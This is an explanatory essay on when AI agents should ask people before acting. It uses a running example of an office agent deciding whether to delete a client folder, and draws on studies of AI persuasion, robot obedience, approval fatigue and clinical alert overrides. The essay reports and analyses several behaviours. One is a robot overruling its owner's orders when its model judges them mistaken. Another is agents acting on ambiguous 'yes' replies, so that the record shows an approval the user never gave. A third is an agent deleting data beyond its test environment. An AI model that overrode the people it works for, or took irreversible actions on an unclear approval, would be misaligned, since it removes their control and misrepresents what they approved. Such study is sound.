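A well-argued message may persuade even a person who has relevant knowledge. The best recent evidence on how persuasive AI systems can be is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, shifted agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

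The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05).

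An agent that attaches a 300-word case for deletion to its question may therefore persuade the person to agree with it, and the person may not notice if one of its claims is wrong. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, but that would not help much here because the agent may act on the reply within minutes.

These experiments are very different from the case of the office manager and her folder. The experts in the study did the persuading, and their targets were online survey participants discussing politics or a charity donation with a partner whose task was to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether an AI can talk a specialist out of a correct answer in her own field, or whether a single message from an agent that isn't trying to persuade has a similar effect. Knowing more about the issue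 only slightly reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. But being well informed about housing policy is different from having set up the quarterly report oneself. Someone who remembers setting it up may be almost impossible to argue out of that memory, while someone who only half remembers may assume that the agent has checked.

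### What it costs to follow a fallible person

If the respondent does have something of her own to contribute but sometimes gets it wrong, should the agent do as she says? Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a robot whose owner gives it an order at every step. They both want what is best for the owner. She knows what she values and the robot doesn't, but she makes mistakes. The probability that she orders action *a* is proportional to

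exp(*Q*(*a*)/β),

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. When β is close to zero she always orders the best action, and when it is very large her orders are random. The robot can obey every order. Alternatively, it can use all her orders so far to estimate what she values, and then do whatever that estimate recommends.

Milli and colleagues prove that obeying every order is optimal only if the owner is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that has a correct model of her and acts optimally on it does better on average than one that always obeys, because it can recognise an order as a mistake when it conflicts with the pattern of her other orders. The more erratic she is, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the longer it takes to develop, because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants. An agent that has received only one reply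 from a new manager has no pattern to compare that reply with.

This advice can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot that also tracked irrelevant features still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot that was missing relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

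One of their examples shows how this happens. Three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. At the design firm, the actions could be keeping the folder, archiving it and deleting it, and the features could be space freed and tidiness. If the office manager gives these features the weights *v* and *w*, the actions are worth −(*v* + *w*), 0 and *v* + *w*. No choice of weights makes archiving better than both of the others, so if she orders the agent to archive the folder, it concludes that she has made a mistake and overrules her. Now suppose there is a third feature that the agent doesn't know about, whether the client's drafts survive, on which keeping and archiving score 1 and deleting scores 0. If she gives the three features weights of 1, 1 and 3, keeping is worth 1, archiving 3 and deleting 2. Her order was the best one available, and the agent took it for a mistake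 only because it didn't know about the third feature.

The proofs assume that the owner and robot share the same goal, that the owner knows what she values, and that no step affects the next. The last assumption lets the robot recover from a wrong guess on the following turn, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of the drafts can't undo its mistake. The model also doesn't account for authority, so it doesn't show that an agent may go ahead after the office manager has said no, however erratic she has been in the past.

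### When the agent's confidence is the mistake

An agent that doesn't ask because it thinks it knows better is relying on its own estimate of how much it knows. If that estimate is wrong, more thinking along the same lines may not reveal the error, which is the best argument for asking a person even when she is less accurate on average. The agent at PocketOS, for example, may have been certain that the deletion would stay inside the test environment, in which case asking would have seemed a waste of somebody's time.

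Suppose the agent misjudges 10 folders in every 100 and the office manager misjudges 25, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will disagree with the agent about seven or eight of the 10 folders it misjudged and 22 or 23 of the 90 it judged correctly. If the agent checks whenever they disagree, it will make about 30 checks and catch seven or eight errors. The checks are well worth making if each one means reading an access log and an error means losing a client's files, but they would be a nuisance if the agent could restore a folder in a minute.

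The benefit vanishes if the manager makes the same mistakes as the agent, as she will if she has only read its summary. It also depends on how the agent uses her disagreement. Averaging a good forecast with many poor ones can make it worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the ten best scored −0.26. So her disagreement is usually more useful as a reason for the agent to recheck its answer than as another answer to average in.

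Milli and colleagues offer a way for a robot to detect misplaced confidence in its model of its owner. One version of their robot will nearly always agree with the owner's first order if its model of her is right. The researchers had it obey her first ten orders regardless and work out, for each one, whether it would have agreed had that order been the first. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results of robots that were missing features and did not worsen the results of the others. An office agent could keep a similar count. If it would overrule the office manager on about every third folder, she may be careless with folders, but the agent should first ask her what she is considering that it isn't.

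## Does the person understand what is being asked?

The design firm's agent may have spent an hour reading through the shared drive before it asks about the old campaign folder. The office manager sees the question between two phone calls. Suppose it reads: "Campaign assets dir is stale. OK to prune it, or archive first?"

She may not realise which campaign the agent means or know that "dir" means folder. "Prune" could mean deleting the whole folder or only the oldest drafts. The message also combines two questions, whether the agent may delete and whether it should keep a copy. Both depend on whether anything still uses the folder, which the agent never asks.

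If the person types "yes", she could mean that the agent may delete the folder, that it should archive the folder first, or only that she agrees the folder is old. The agent may pick one meaning and carry on, which would be a silent failure even if she knew everything the agent needed and had plenty of time to reply.

### What to add to a question

Robotics researchers worked on this problem well before language-model agents existed. In *Phrasing Questions*, Kruijff and Brenner (2009) argued that a robot must make clear what its question is about and what kind of answer it needs. The message about the "campaign assets dir" makes neither clear. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) also studied robots' questions, in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*.

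The same three researchers published two more experiments in 2012, with people who were not supervising the robot and so might not understand its situation. In one, a toy robot needed help recognising shapes during a block-building task. In the other, a mobile robot needed help working out where it was in a building. People secretly controlled both robots. The researchers tested four additions to the robot's question: the context around the robot, its guess at the answer, how uncertain it was, and feedback about the sensors behind the guess.

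The same combination of additions produced the most accurate replies in both experiments. It also beat the combination that a group of human–robot interaction specialists had predicted would be best, so a designer's intuition about what a respondent needs to hear may be unreliable. *Ask The Right Question* (Goodwin, 2012), a blog post about the experiments, reports that the robots had to put a question in context to get a correct answer. People also took more care over their replies when a robot expressed uncertainty, although they did not seem to notice the uncertainty. The participants were under time pressure and free to ignore the robot, much like a busy office manager.

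Adding more context does not always make a question easier to understand. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010) treats the amount of context and its level as separate choices. An agent could attach a thousand lines of access log to its question and still leave out the client's name, which the office manager would recognise.

It is less clear whether an office agent should include its own guess in its question. In the robot experiments, the person could look at the block or the corridor and see whether the guess was right. The office manager cannot see the folder that way and may accept the guess without evidence, as the temporary replacement did.

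People do not always absorb a machine's mistakes, however. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which an interviewer mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. When the interviewer was human, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of people who had heard no false details. When a small humanoid robot followed the same script, the false details had no effect. But those witnesses had seen the scene, whereas the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments mostly had no such memory to rely on, and inaccurate claims did sway them. It is probably safer for the agent to say what it is unsure of and withhold its guess until the office manager has replied.

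Sometimes a person can't see enough to answer a question, however it is worded. The robot in *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance* (2016) estimates beforehand how well a person could answer from the image it would send. In one example, the robot finds two sites hard to judge. It predicts that people would find one site easy to judge from its image and the other difficult, so it asks about the easy one and drives to the other for a closer look. The people it asked in this example always succeeded, compared with 12% under a benchmark method for choosing what to ask. Similarly, when the office agent can show the manager only a list of file names such as "final_v3_b", it may do better to open the files itself.

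### Choosing words by how a listener would take them

Before sending a question, an agent can also work out how a person is likely to interpret it. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex et al., 2014) describes a team of robots that did this while assembling IKEA tables. When they got stuck, they asked a nearby person for help. They chose their words by reversing the process robots use to follow spoken commands, starting with the action they wanted and finding the words most likely to bring it about.

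The method has four steps:

1. The robot compares the state it expected with what its motion-tracking cameras detect. If it should be holding a table leg and isn't, it works out what a person could do to fix that.
2. A small grammar generates candidate requests from a few verbs, objects and prepositions, such as "give me the white leg" with or without a phrase saying where the leg is.
3. The robot scores each candidate by how well its words fit the action it wants, and keeps the best few.
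4. For each of those, it estimates the probability that a listener would choose the intended action, and it speaks the request with the highest probability.

The fourth step is the new one. Let *f*(*i*) be how well a request fits an interpretation *i*. The probability that the listener gets it right is then

(sum of *f*(*i*) over interpretations with the intended action) / (sum of *f*(*i*) over all interpretations).

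Suppose there are two white legs, one on a black table and one on the floor, and the robot needs the one on the table. "Give me the white leg" might fit both legs with a score of 0.9 each, so the listener has a 0.9/1.8 = 50% chance of picking the right one. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the right leg a little less well, at 0.8, because there are more words to match, but it might fit the wrong leg at only 0.1. The listener's chance of picking the right leg is then 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. A robot that stopped after the third step would choose the shorter request because it would not check what else the words could mean.

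Tellex and colleagues tested the requests on online workers, who saw a picture of a scene, read a request, and chose which of five videos showed the help the robot needed. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| How the robot chose its request | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plea | "Help me." | 21.0% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47.0% |
| Best fit to the action | "Give me the white leg." | 52.3% |
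| Most likely to be understood | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | A request to take the leg "on the table" and put it in the robot's hand | 94.0% |

Modelling the listener helped, but the robot's model was crude. For example, many people confused a leg "near" the black table with one "under" it. The researchers' own wording was far more successful, because they had tested requests on online workers and revised them until they were clear.

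In a second test, 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped the robots when asked. With the listener model, 77.6% of their interventions were free of errors, compared with 57.1% when the robots only said "Please help me." People satisfied 80% of requests within a minute with the model and 70.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Tellex and colleagues think the difference wasn't clearer because people could make several attempts. Someone who picked up the wrong leg could put it down and try another. The office manager has no second attempt if the agent deletes the folder as soon as she says "yes".

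A language-model agent can use more than a handful of verbs, and it could do something similar by giving its draft question to a second model that has seen none of its work. If that model can't identify which folder the question is about, the office manager may not be able to either. But a question that passes this test may still confuse the manager, because a model will probably interpret "dir" and "prune" correctly. A model also judged the help requests in ImpasseBench, so the same doubt applies to them.

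### When "yes" answers only half the question

*DelegationBench* tests what happens when an agent gets a one-word answer to a question that needed more. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction from a user, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact (such as which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means) or refuse. The three annotators who labelled the scenarios for Pochampally often disagreed about the right response.

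In a follow-up, Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for models to carry out with simulated tools. Whenever a model ended its turn with a question, it received the same scripted reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action." Eight models produced 227 such questions. Pochampally sorted them by type before looking at what the models did next.

| What the model asked for | Went on to act after the "yes" |
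|---|---|
| Permission for one action | 97.5% |
| Permission mixed with a missing fact | 75.0% |
| A choice between alternatives | 65.0% |
| When to act | 33.3% |

The models that didn't act mostly asked again or asked for the information they still lacked. These failures were visible, and a real user would have had to send a second message. The models that acted on an incomplete answer are more worrying. If an agent asks "shall I delete this or archive it?", gets the reply "yes" and deletes, the agent has made the choice itself, but the record will show that the user approved it. Every model that went on to act used the tool the scenario had proposed, and two reviewers judged that all 40 of the calls they checked matched the proposed action. That doesn't show that a real user who typed "yes" would have meant that action. The replies were scripted, so the results also don't show how often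 people answer only "yes" to a question that needs more.

Agents seem especially likely to ask compound questions when they lack both permission and a fact. In a separate part of the study, Pochampally built cases where both were missing. The scoring counted 51 of the models' questions in these cases as requests for permission alone, but all 51 also named the missing fact. The models' accuracy on these cases could be as low as 29.6% or as high as 100%, depending on how one counts those questions.

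Fuller replies worked better in a small test with messaging tasks. When the reply approved the action with a change, four of the five model families carried out the changed action in all 15 of their runs, and the fifth did so in 13. After a plain approval, two of the families often asked again, and one acted as approved in only 6 of 15 runs. In an earlier version of these tasks, the models had not seen the text of the message they were supposed to send, and they nearly always asked again after an approval because "yes" didn't specify what to write. A plain refusal was clear enough, at least as a prohibition, and none of the models took the forbidden action in 268 runs.

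A "no" can still leave unclear what the agent should do instead. The World Economic Forum's *This algorithm lets robots ask you a question if you've confused them* (2017) describes a robot asked for a wrench when two are on the table. If the person rejects the first one, the robot hands over the other without asking again. This works because there are only two possibilities. If the office manager says no to deleting the folder, she may want it archived, left alone, or deleted next month after the client signs off, and the agent can't infer which.

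### Rewriting the question

The agent's message to the office manager could have read:

> I'm freeing up space on the shared drive, which will be full at about four today. The folder "Lakeside campaign 2023" is one of the largest on it (list of files attached). Nobody has opened it for months, but I can't see whether any program reads it automatically. Does any person or program still need this folder where it is? You can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". I'll ask you separately before I move or delete anything.

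The client's name and the year make it harder for her to confuse the folder with the previous year's, and she can check the list of files if she isn't sure. She no longer has to interpret "dir", "stale" or "prune". Because she knows why the agent is asking and when the drive will be full, she can judge whether there is time to ring the contractor.

The phrase "any person or program" makes it clear that scripts count as well as colleagues. The agent also says exactly what it couldn't find out, without telling her that it's 90% sure the folder is unused. It offers "I don't know" as an answer, which makes it easier for her to admit that she has no idea, so the agent can notice a problem it might otherwise have missed.

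The new message contains one factual question. If she answers "no", the agent can then ask, "May I move 'Lakeside campaign 2023' to the spare disk today?" This names a single action, so a plain "yes" is enough. The agent has to send two messages instead of one, and the first is much longer than the original. She may only skim it, so the agent should cut anything that wouldn't change her answer.

### Checking that she understood

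A person can misunderstand even a careful question, and a second "yes" is weak evidence that she understood it. If the agent writes "So you're happy for me to delete the 2023 folder?", she can agree again without noticing the year. It is better to ask for an answer that would be different if she had misunderstood. The agent could show her three similar folders and ask which one they are discussing. The online workers who had to pick one of five videos did much the same thing, and their choices exposed misunderstandings that a "yes, I understand" would have hidden.

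Before taking an irreversible action, the agent can ask the person to restate the situation in her own words. She should describe what will happen as well as which folder it will happen to. If she says "you're putting the old Lakeside files into storage" when the agent is about to destroy the only copy, the agent learns of the misunderstanding before it acts.

Restating each question takes effort, and she would soon resent doing it for every file. Suppose a restatement takes her half a minute, she misreads 8 questions in 100, and restating exposes 6 of those misreadings. She would spend 50 minutes restating 100 questions, or about eight minutes for each misunderstanding caught. That makes sense only for actions that can't be undone, which were rare in Anthropic's study.

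The office manager may also want to ask something. Some of the people helping to build the IKEA tables answered the robots' requests with questions, which the robots could not answer. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would put to a household robot, and sorted them into 70 subcategories. A single message could hardly anticipate so wide a range. If she can write back "do you mean the print files or the drafts?" and get an answer immediately, the agent can leave more out of its first message.

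Asking the person to restate the request may not show whether she understands it, because she may just rearrange the agent's words. A question about a consequence the agent hasn't mentioned is harder to answer that way. For example, the agent might ask what she would do if the client wanted the drafts back next month. If she says she would get them from the archive, but there won't be an archive, she hasn't understood what she is about to approve.

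## How often is the answer right?

Someone who knows the answer and understands the question can still reply wrongly, usually with no sign that the answer is wrong. The office manager may tap "yes" when she meant "no", or approve the agent's twentieth message of the morning without reading it. She may also think the question through and reach a different conclusion from an equally competent colleague.

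### Approval by habit

The best recent figures on inattentive answers come from coding agents. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company began replacing most of these permission prompts with an automatic check for many users. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts.

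That figure could reflect careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. Measuring accuracy requires knowing which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt had been changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

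The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even early on, they approved about five in six, so tiredness within the session explains only a small part of the problem. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing a replacement for human review. Developers protecting their own files might do better, but they would have to do much better for their approval to be much of a safeguard.

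People seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for permission prompts. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they judge them more accurately, because a user can reject a plan as a matter of taste. Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided some permission prompts, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

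### Warnings that doctors override

Hospitals have dealt with the same problem for longer. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor with a warning when, for example, two drugs may interact badly, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. Overriding it is much like answering "yes" when an agent asks whether to do something that looks risky.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

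Many of these overrides are correct. The patient may have taken both drugs for years, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the interaction. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, in which between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. That range is too wide to give a general error rate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate, so clinicians were wrong to continue about a third of the time. In 45 of the 158, the combination of drugs could have caused a sharp fall in blood pressure. It is harder to say how many patients were harmed, because only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed examined clinical outcomes.

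Alert fatigue has two common explanations. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians, which included more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

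Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline steadily over the following months, as it should have if clinicians had stopped noticing them. The evidence therefore favours the first explanation, although the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

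If office workers respond similarly, a question that the agent could have answered by checking a log wastes the manager's time and makes her less likely to think about the next question, which may be one only she can answer.

### When competent people disagree

Careful people can give different answers too. The three computer-science students who labelled DelegationBench's 156 scenarios worked independently, with written definitions of each response. Pochampally measured how far they agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is

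1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On average, two annotators disagreed about 23% of the time on whether the agent should act or hold back. Given how often they chose each answer, they would have disagreed about 50% of the time by chance, so alpha was .543. It fell to .437 when the annotators also had to agree on why the agent should hold back, such as lacking permission or lacking a fact.

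These figures imply that the three annotators split two to one over whether to act in 53 of the 156 scenarios. If every scenario has one right answer, at least one annotator was wrong in each of those 53, so their average accuracy was at most 89%. It was lower if all three were ever wrong together.

The annotators' confidence was a poor guide to who was right. One annotator gave the highest possible confidence rating to 155 of the 156 scenarios, yet disagreed with the other two in 16% of the cases where those two agreed about whether to act. For the least confident annotator, the figure was 18%.

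The annotators were also judging on behalf of an imaginary user. If an office manager is authorized to decide what the firm deletes, her "yes" gives the agent permission even if a colleague would have said no. Disagreement matters more when the agent could have asked any of several people, because the outcome then depends on who was available.

Written criteria may help reviewers agree. Reviewers judging whether medical overrides were appropriate agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two people, between 0.79 and 0.97. For pairs of DelegationBench annotators deciding whether to act, kappa was between 0.47 and 0.60. At least some of the medical reviewers worked from published guidelines, but judging a drug combination may simply be easier than judging how much freedom a user meant to give an agent.

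### How accurate does the answer have to be?

Suppose again that the agent sees a 10% chance of harm in deleting the campaign folder, and that a respondent who is right 90% of the time, whether the deletion is harmful or safe, replies "safe". Let *h* be the chance of harm before the reply and *a* her accuracy. The chance of harm after the reply is

*h*(1 − *a*) / (*h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*),

which is 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%. If she were right only 60% of the time, it would be 6.9%.

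Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the firm loses 1,000 from a harmful deletion, gains 10 from a successful one, and neither gains nor loses by leaving the folder alone.

| What the agent has heard | Chance of harm | Average result of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | −91 |
| "Safe" from one respondent, 60% accurate | 6.9% | −60 |
| "Safe" from one respondent, 90% accurate | 1.2% | −2.3 |
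| "Safe" from two independent respondents, each 90% accurate | 0.14% | +8.6 |

Deleting the folder is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10/1,010, or just under 1%. A single respondent would have to be about 92% accurate to bring the chance that low. Asking only the 90% accurate respondent is therefore pointless, because the agent should leave the folder alone whatever she says. Her approval would be enough if the firm had a backup that reduced the harm of a mistake from 1,000 to 500.

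A second opinion makes the agent more cautious as well as better informed. If the folder is safe to delete, both respondents will say so only 81% of the time, and the agent will leave it taking up space the other 19%. With respondents who are only 60% accurate, the agent would need six independent replies of "safe" in a row, which it would get for only about one safe folder in 20.

The calculation also assumes that the respondent recognises harmful and safe actions equally well, which a person who approves by habit doesn't. Suppose she catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and approves 97% of safe ones. If a tenth of the commands are dangerous, she is right about 89% of the time, almost as often as the respondent in the example. Yet her "yes" lowers the chance of harm only from 10% to 9.0%. Her "no" is more informative, raising the chance to about a third, because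 she rarely refuses anything. After 50 prompts, when she catches just 5% of dangerous commands, her "yes" lowers the chance only to 9.8%.

A reviewer deciding how much to trust an approval should ask how often the person who gave it catches harmful actions. That person's overall accuracy can be high simply because most of the actions they see are safe.

### Asking again

Asking the same person again does little to check their answer, as Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) point out in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*. They modelled robots that lose track of where they are in a building and ask people in nearby offices. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot is outside room 12 will say so however many times it asks, so their model does not treat a repeated question as a new observation. Repetition does help with a noisy distance sensor, because its readings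 vary slightly and the robot can average out the errors over ten of them.

Rosenthal and colleagues assumed this without testing it, and the assumption is a little too strict for an office. Asking again can catch a slip, because if the manager tapped the wrong button, she will probably tap the right one the second time. But if she mistakenly believes that the contractor's script was switched off last year, she'll give the same answer again.

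The value of a second reply therefore depends on how many of her mistakes are slips. Suppose again that she is 90% accurate and says "safe" twice. If half of her mistakes are slips and the rest are false beliefs, the chance of harm falls from 1.2% to about 0.7%, which is low enough to justify deleting the folder. If only a tenth are slips, it falls to 1.1%, which is still too high. Two independent people who both said "safe" would lower it to 0.14%.

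But two people's answers are not always independent. Suppose the agent sends the office manager and the accountant the same access log, which records when colleagues open files but not when programs do. Both see that nobody has opened the folder for eight months and reply that it's unused. Each may have thought carefully, but they made the same mistake because they relied on the same incomplete log. Asking a third person to look at it would add very little.

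Anthropic's experiment shows that people and software can make the same errors. The company ran its automatic check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The check blocked 937 (89%) and let 116 through. The testers caught six of those 116, but they would have caught about 16 if their successes had been unrelated to the software's. Adding a human reviewer to the automatic check would have reduced the number of dangerous commands getting through from 116 to 110. Anthropic doesn't describe the missed commands, but some may have looked harmless to anyone reading the text of the prompt.

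A second respondent is more useful if she has her own source of information. The accountant could open the latest quarterly report and see where its figures came from, and the contractor could check his list of scripts. Their answers could still be wrong, but not because of a gap in the access log.

### A drone that misjudged its helper

An agent rarely knows how accurate its respondent is. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested how much it matters if a robot misjudges this accuracy. In the simulation, a drone had ten minutes to catch a moving target on the ground. It could ask a simulated person questions such as whether the target was south of the lake. The drone used each answer as evidence, along with what its camera detected, to update its estimate of the target's location. When the simulated person answered 90% of questions and was set to be 90% accurate, the drone caught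 the target in 82% of 250 runs, compared with 63% without help.

The researchers then varied the helper's true accuracy from 30% to 95%, separately varied the accuracy the drone assumed, and ran each combination 50 times. A helper who was right half the time was no better than no helper, because their yes-or-no answers carried no information. A helper who was right only 30% of the time could still be useful, since the drone could treat a "yes" as evidence for "no".

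The drone's assumption about its helper had no clear effect on its success. The drone did slightly better when it underestimated the helper than when it overestimated them. With only 50 runs per combination, each capture rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the simulation could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The task also allowed for wrong answers, because the drone asked many questions and could turn round if one answer misled it. Burks and colleagues saw this happen when 36 real people took the helper's role. One participant wrongly told the drone that the target was inside a particular area. The answer still drew the drone in roughly the right direction, and its follow-up questions led it to the target. Another participant deliberately gave a false answer to steer the drone away from a town where it kept searching. People who answered more accurately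 tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation between them.

Deleting a folder is much less forgiving than a drone search, so it would be risky to assume that a rough guess at the office manager's accuracy is good enough here too. Whether the agent should act can depend on whether the manager is right 90% or 92% of the time.

### What improves the answers

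Asking fewer questions is the remedy with the most evidence. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to be more selective, which cut alerts by 75%. Clinicians became more willing to accept the rest.

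More specific alerts also seem to get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that appear when a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 of these alerts, or 63%, while the pooled estimate for drug-interaction alerts implies that they accept only about 20%. But a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that clinicians made more accurate decisions, because they can accept alerts without reading them.

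Timing probably matters as well. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. The office manager may answer more carefully if the agent saves its less urgent questions until she finishes her phone calls.

Some newer systems learn which alerts a doctor tends to ignore and stop showing them. This reduces interruptions, but if the doctor has been overriding some warnings by mistake, the system may learn to hide those warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, also discusses ranking alerts by severity and requiring doctors to justify overriding the most serious ones. It reports that all these approaches have proved feasible, but only in single-site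 studies.

An agent that asks people for the grounds of their answer can get a claim it can check, such as "The contractor left in March and took his scripts with him", instead of a bare "yes". The reason can also reveal that the person is relying on the agent's own message. But the medical studies show that giving a reason can easily become another habit. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose their reason for an override from a menu. The most common choice, at 43.9%, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. They wrote an explanation in their own words for only 18 of the 496 overrides. An agent that offers a menu of reasons will probably get the first plausible one, so an open question such as "how do you know?" is likely to be more useful. It also takes longer to answer, so the agent should save it for important decisions.

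Test questions with known answers can show how accurate a respondent is. Anthropic used planted commands to measure its testers' accuracy this way, and nobody could have worked out the 13.6% figure from ordinary approvals. The robots that Rosenthal and colleagues simulated had no such tests, so each robot estimated a person's accuracy from how well the person's answers matched its own beliefs about where it was. This method lowers a person's estimated accuracy when they correct a robot that is confidently wrong.

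In the folder example, the office manager would have to answer about 35 test questions in a row correctly before the agent could be 95% confident that her accuracy was above the required 92%. A shorter test could still expose someone who approves everything. If she catches only 14% of harmful actions, her chance of catching all four in a test with four planted ones is less than one in a thousand. But every test question also interrupts her, and if she responds to questions as the clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study did to reminders, a long series of tests could make her less careful about the real ones.

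## Can the person answer before it is too late?

A correct answer helps only if it arrives before the agent has to act. In an emergency that leaves only seconds, a person may not be able to reply in time, but most office questions allow longer. The design firm's agent can wait an hour or two for the office manager, although the shared drive keeps filling up in the meantime.

### What the wait consists of

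The office manager has to notice the agent's message, deal with any earlier messages, understand the question and reply. Suppose the agent writes at 1:30 and the drive will be full at 4:00. She sees the message at 2:10 and spends 20 minutes on two earlier ones. She then takes five minutes to work out which folder the agent means and 30 minutes to reach the contractor. At 3:05 she tells the agent to copy the folder to the spare disk and then delete the original.

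If copying takes an hour and a half and had to finish by four o'clock, the agent had to start by half past two. The person's reply at 3:05 was therefore 35 minutes too late. A reviewer who compared her reply time with four o'clock would wrongly conclude that she had answered in time.

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of availability. Divide the time into periods, and let *a* be the probability that she is free to answer in any one of them. If the periods are independent, the chance that she is busy in all of the next *T* periods is (1 − *a*)^*T*, so the chance that she replies within *T* periods is

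1 − (1 − *a*)^*T*.

Suppose she is free in one half-hour out of five, so *a* = 0.2. The five half-hours between half past one and four give a 67% chance of a reply, but only two of them fall before the real deadline of half past two, which lowers the chance to 36%. To be 95% sure of a reply, the agent would have to ask seven hours ahead.

In practice, a person's availability in one half-hour isn't independent of the last, because someone who is in a meeting at two is often still in it at half past. If the office manager's free time comes in one block, the agent may reach her immediately or not at all that afternoon, so her calendar would be a better guide than her average availability.

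### When several agents share one person

The formula also assumes that she has only one question to answer. If three agents are waiting for her and she can answer one question in each free half-hour, the second question needs two free half-hours before its deadline, and the third needs three.

| Place in the queue | Answered within 5 periods | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 89% | 99% |
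| Second | 26% | 62% | 93% |
| Third | 6% | 32% | 79% |

The office manager is just as diligent as before, but an agent that is third in line has almost no chance of hearing from her by four o'clock. Each agent's question also delays the others, so an agent that asks her for something it could have looked up may take up the only half-hour in which she could have saved another client's files.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how a group of agents should share one person. In its running example, each agent handles one purchase for a manager but does not know one of her requirements, such as the longest delivery time she would accept. The records of earlier orders may or may not contain it.

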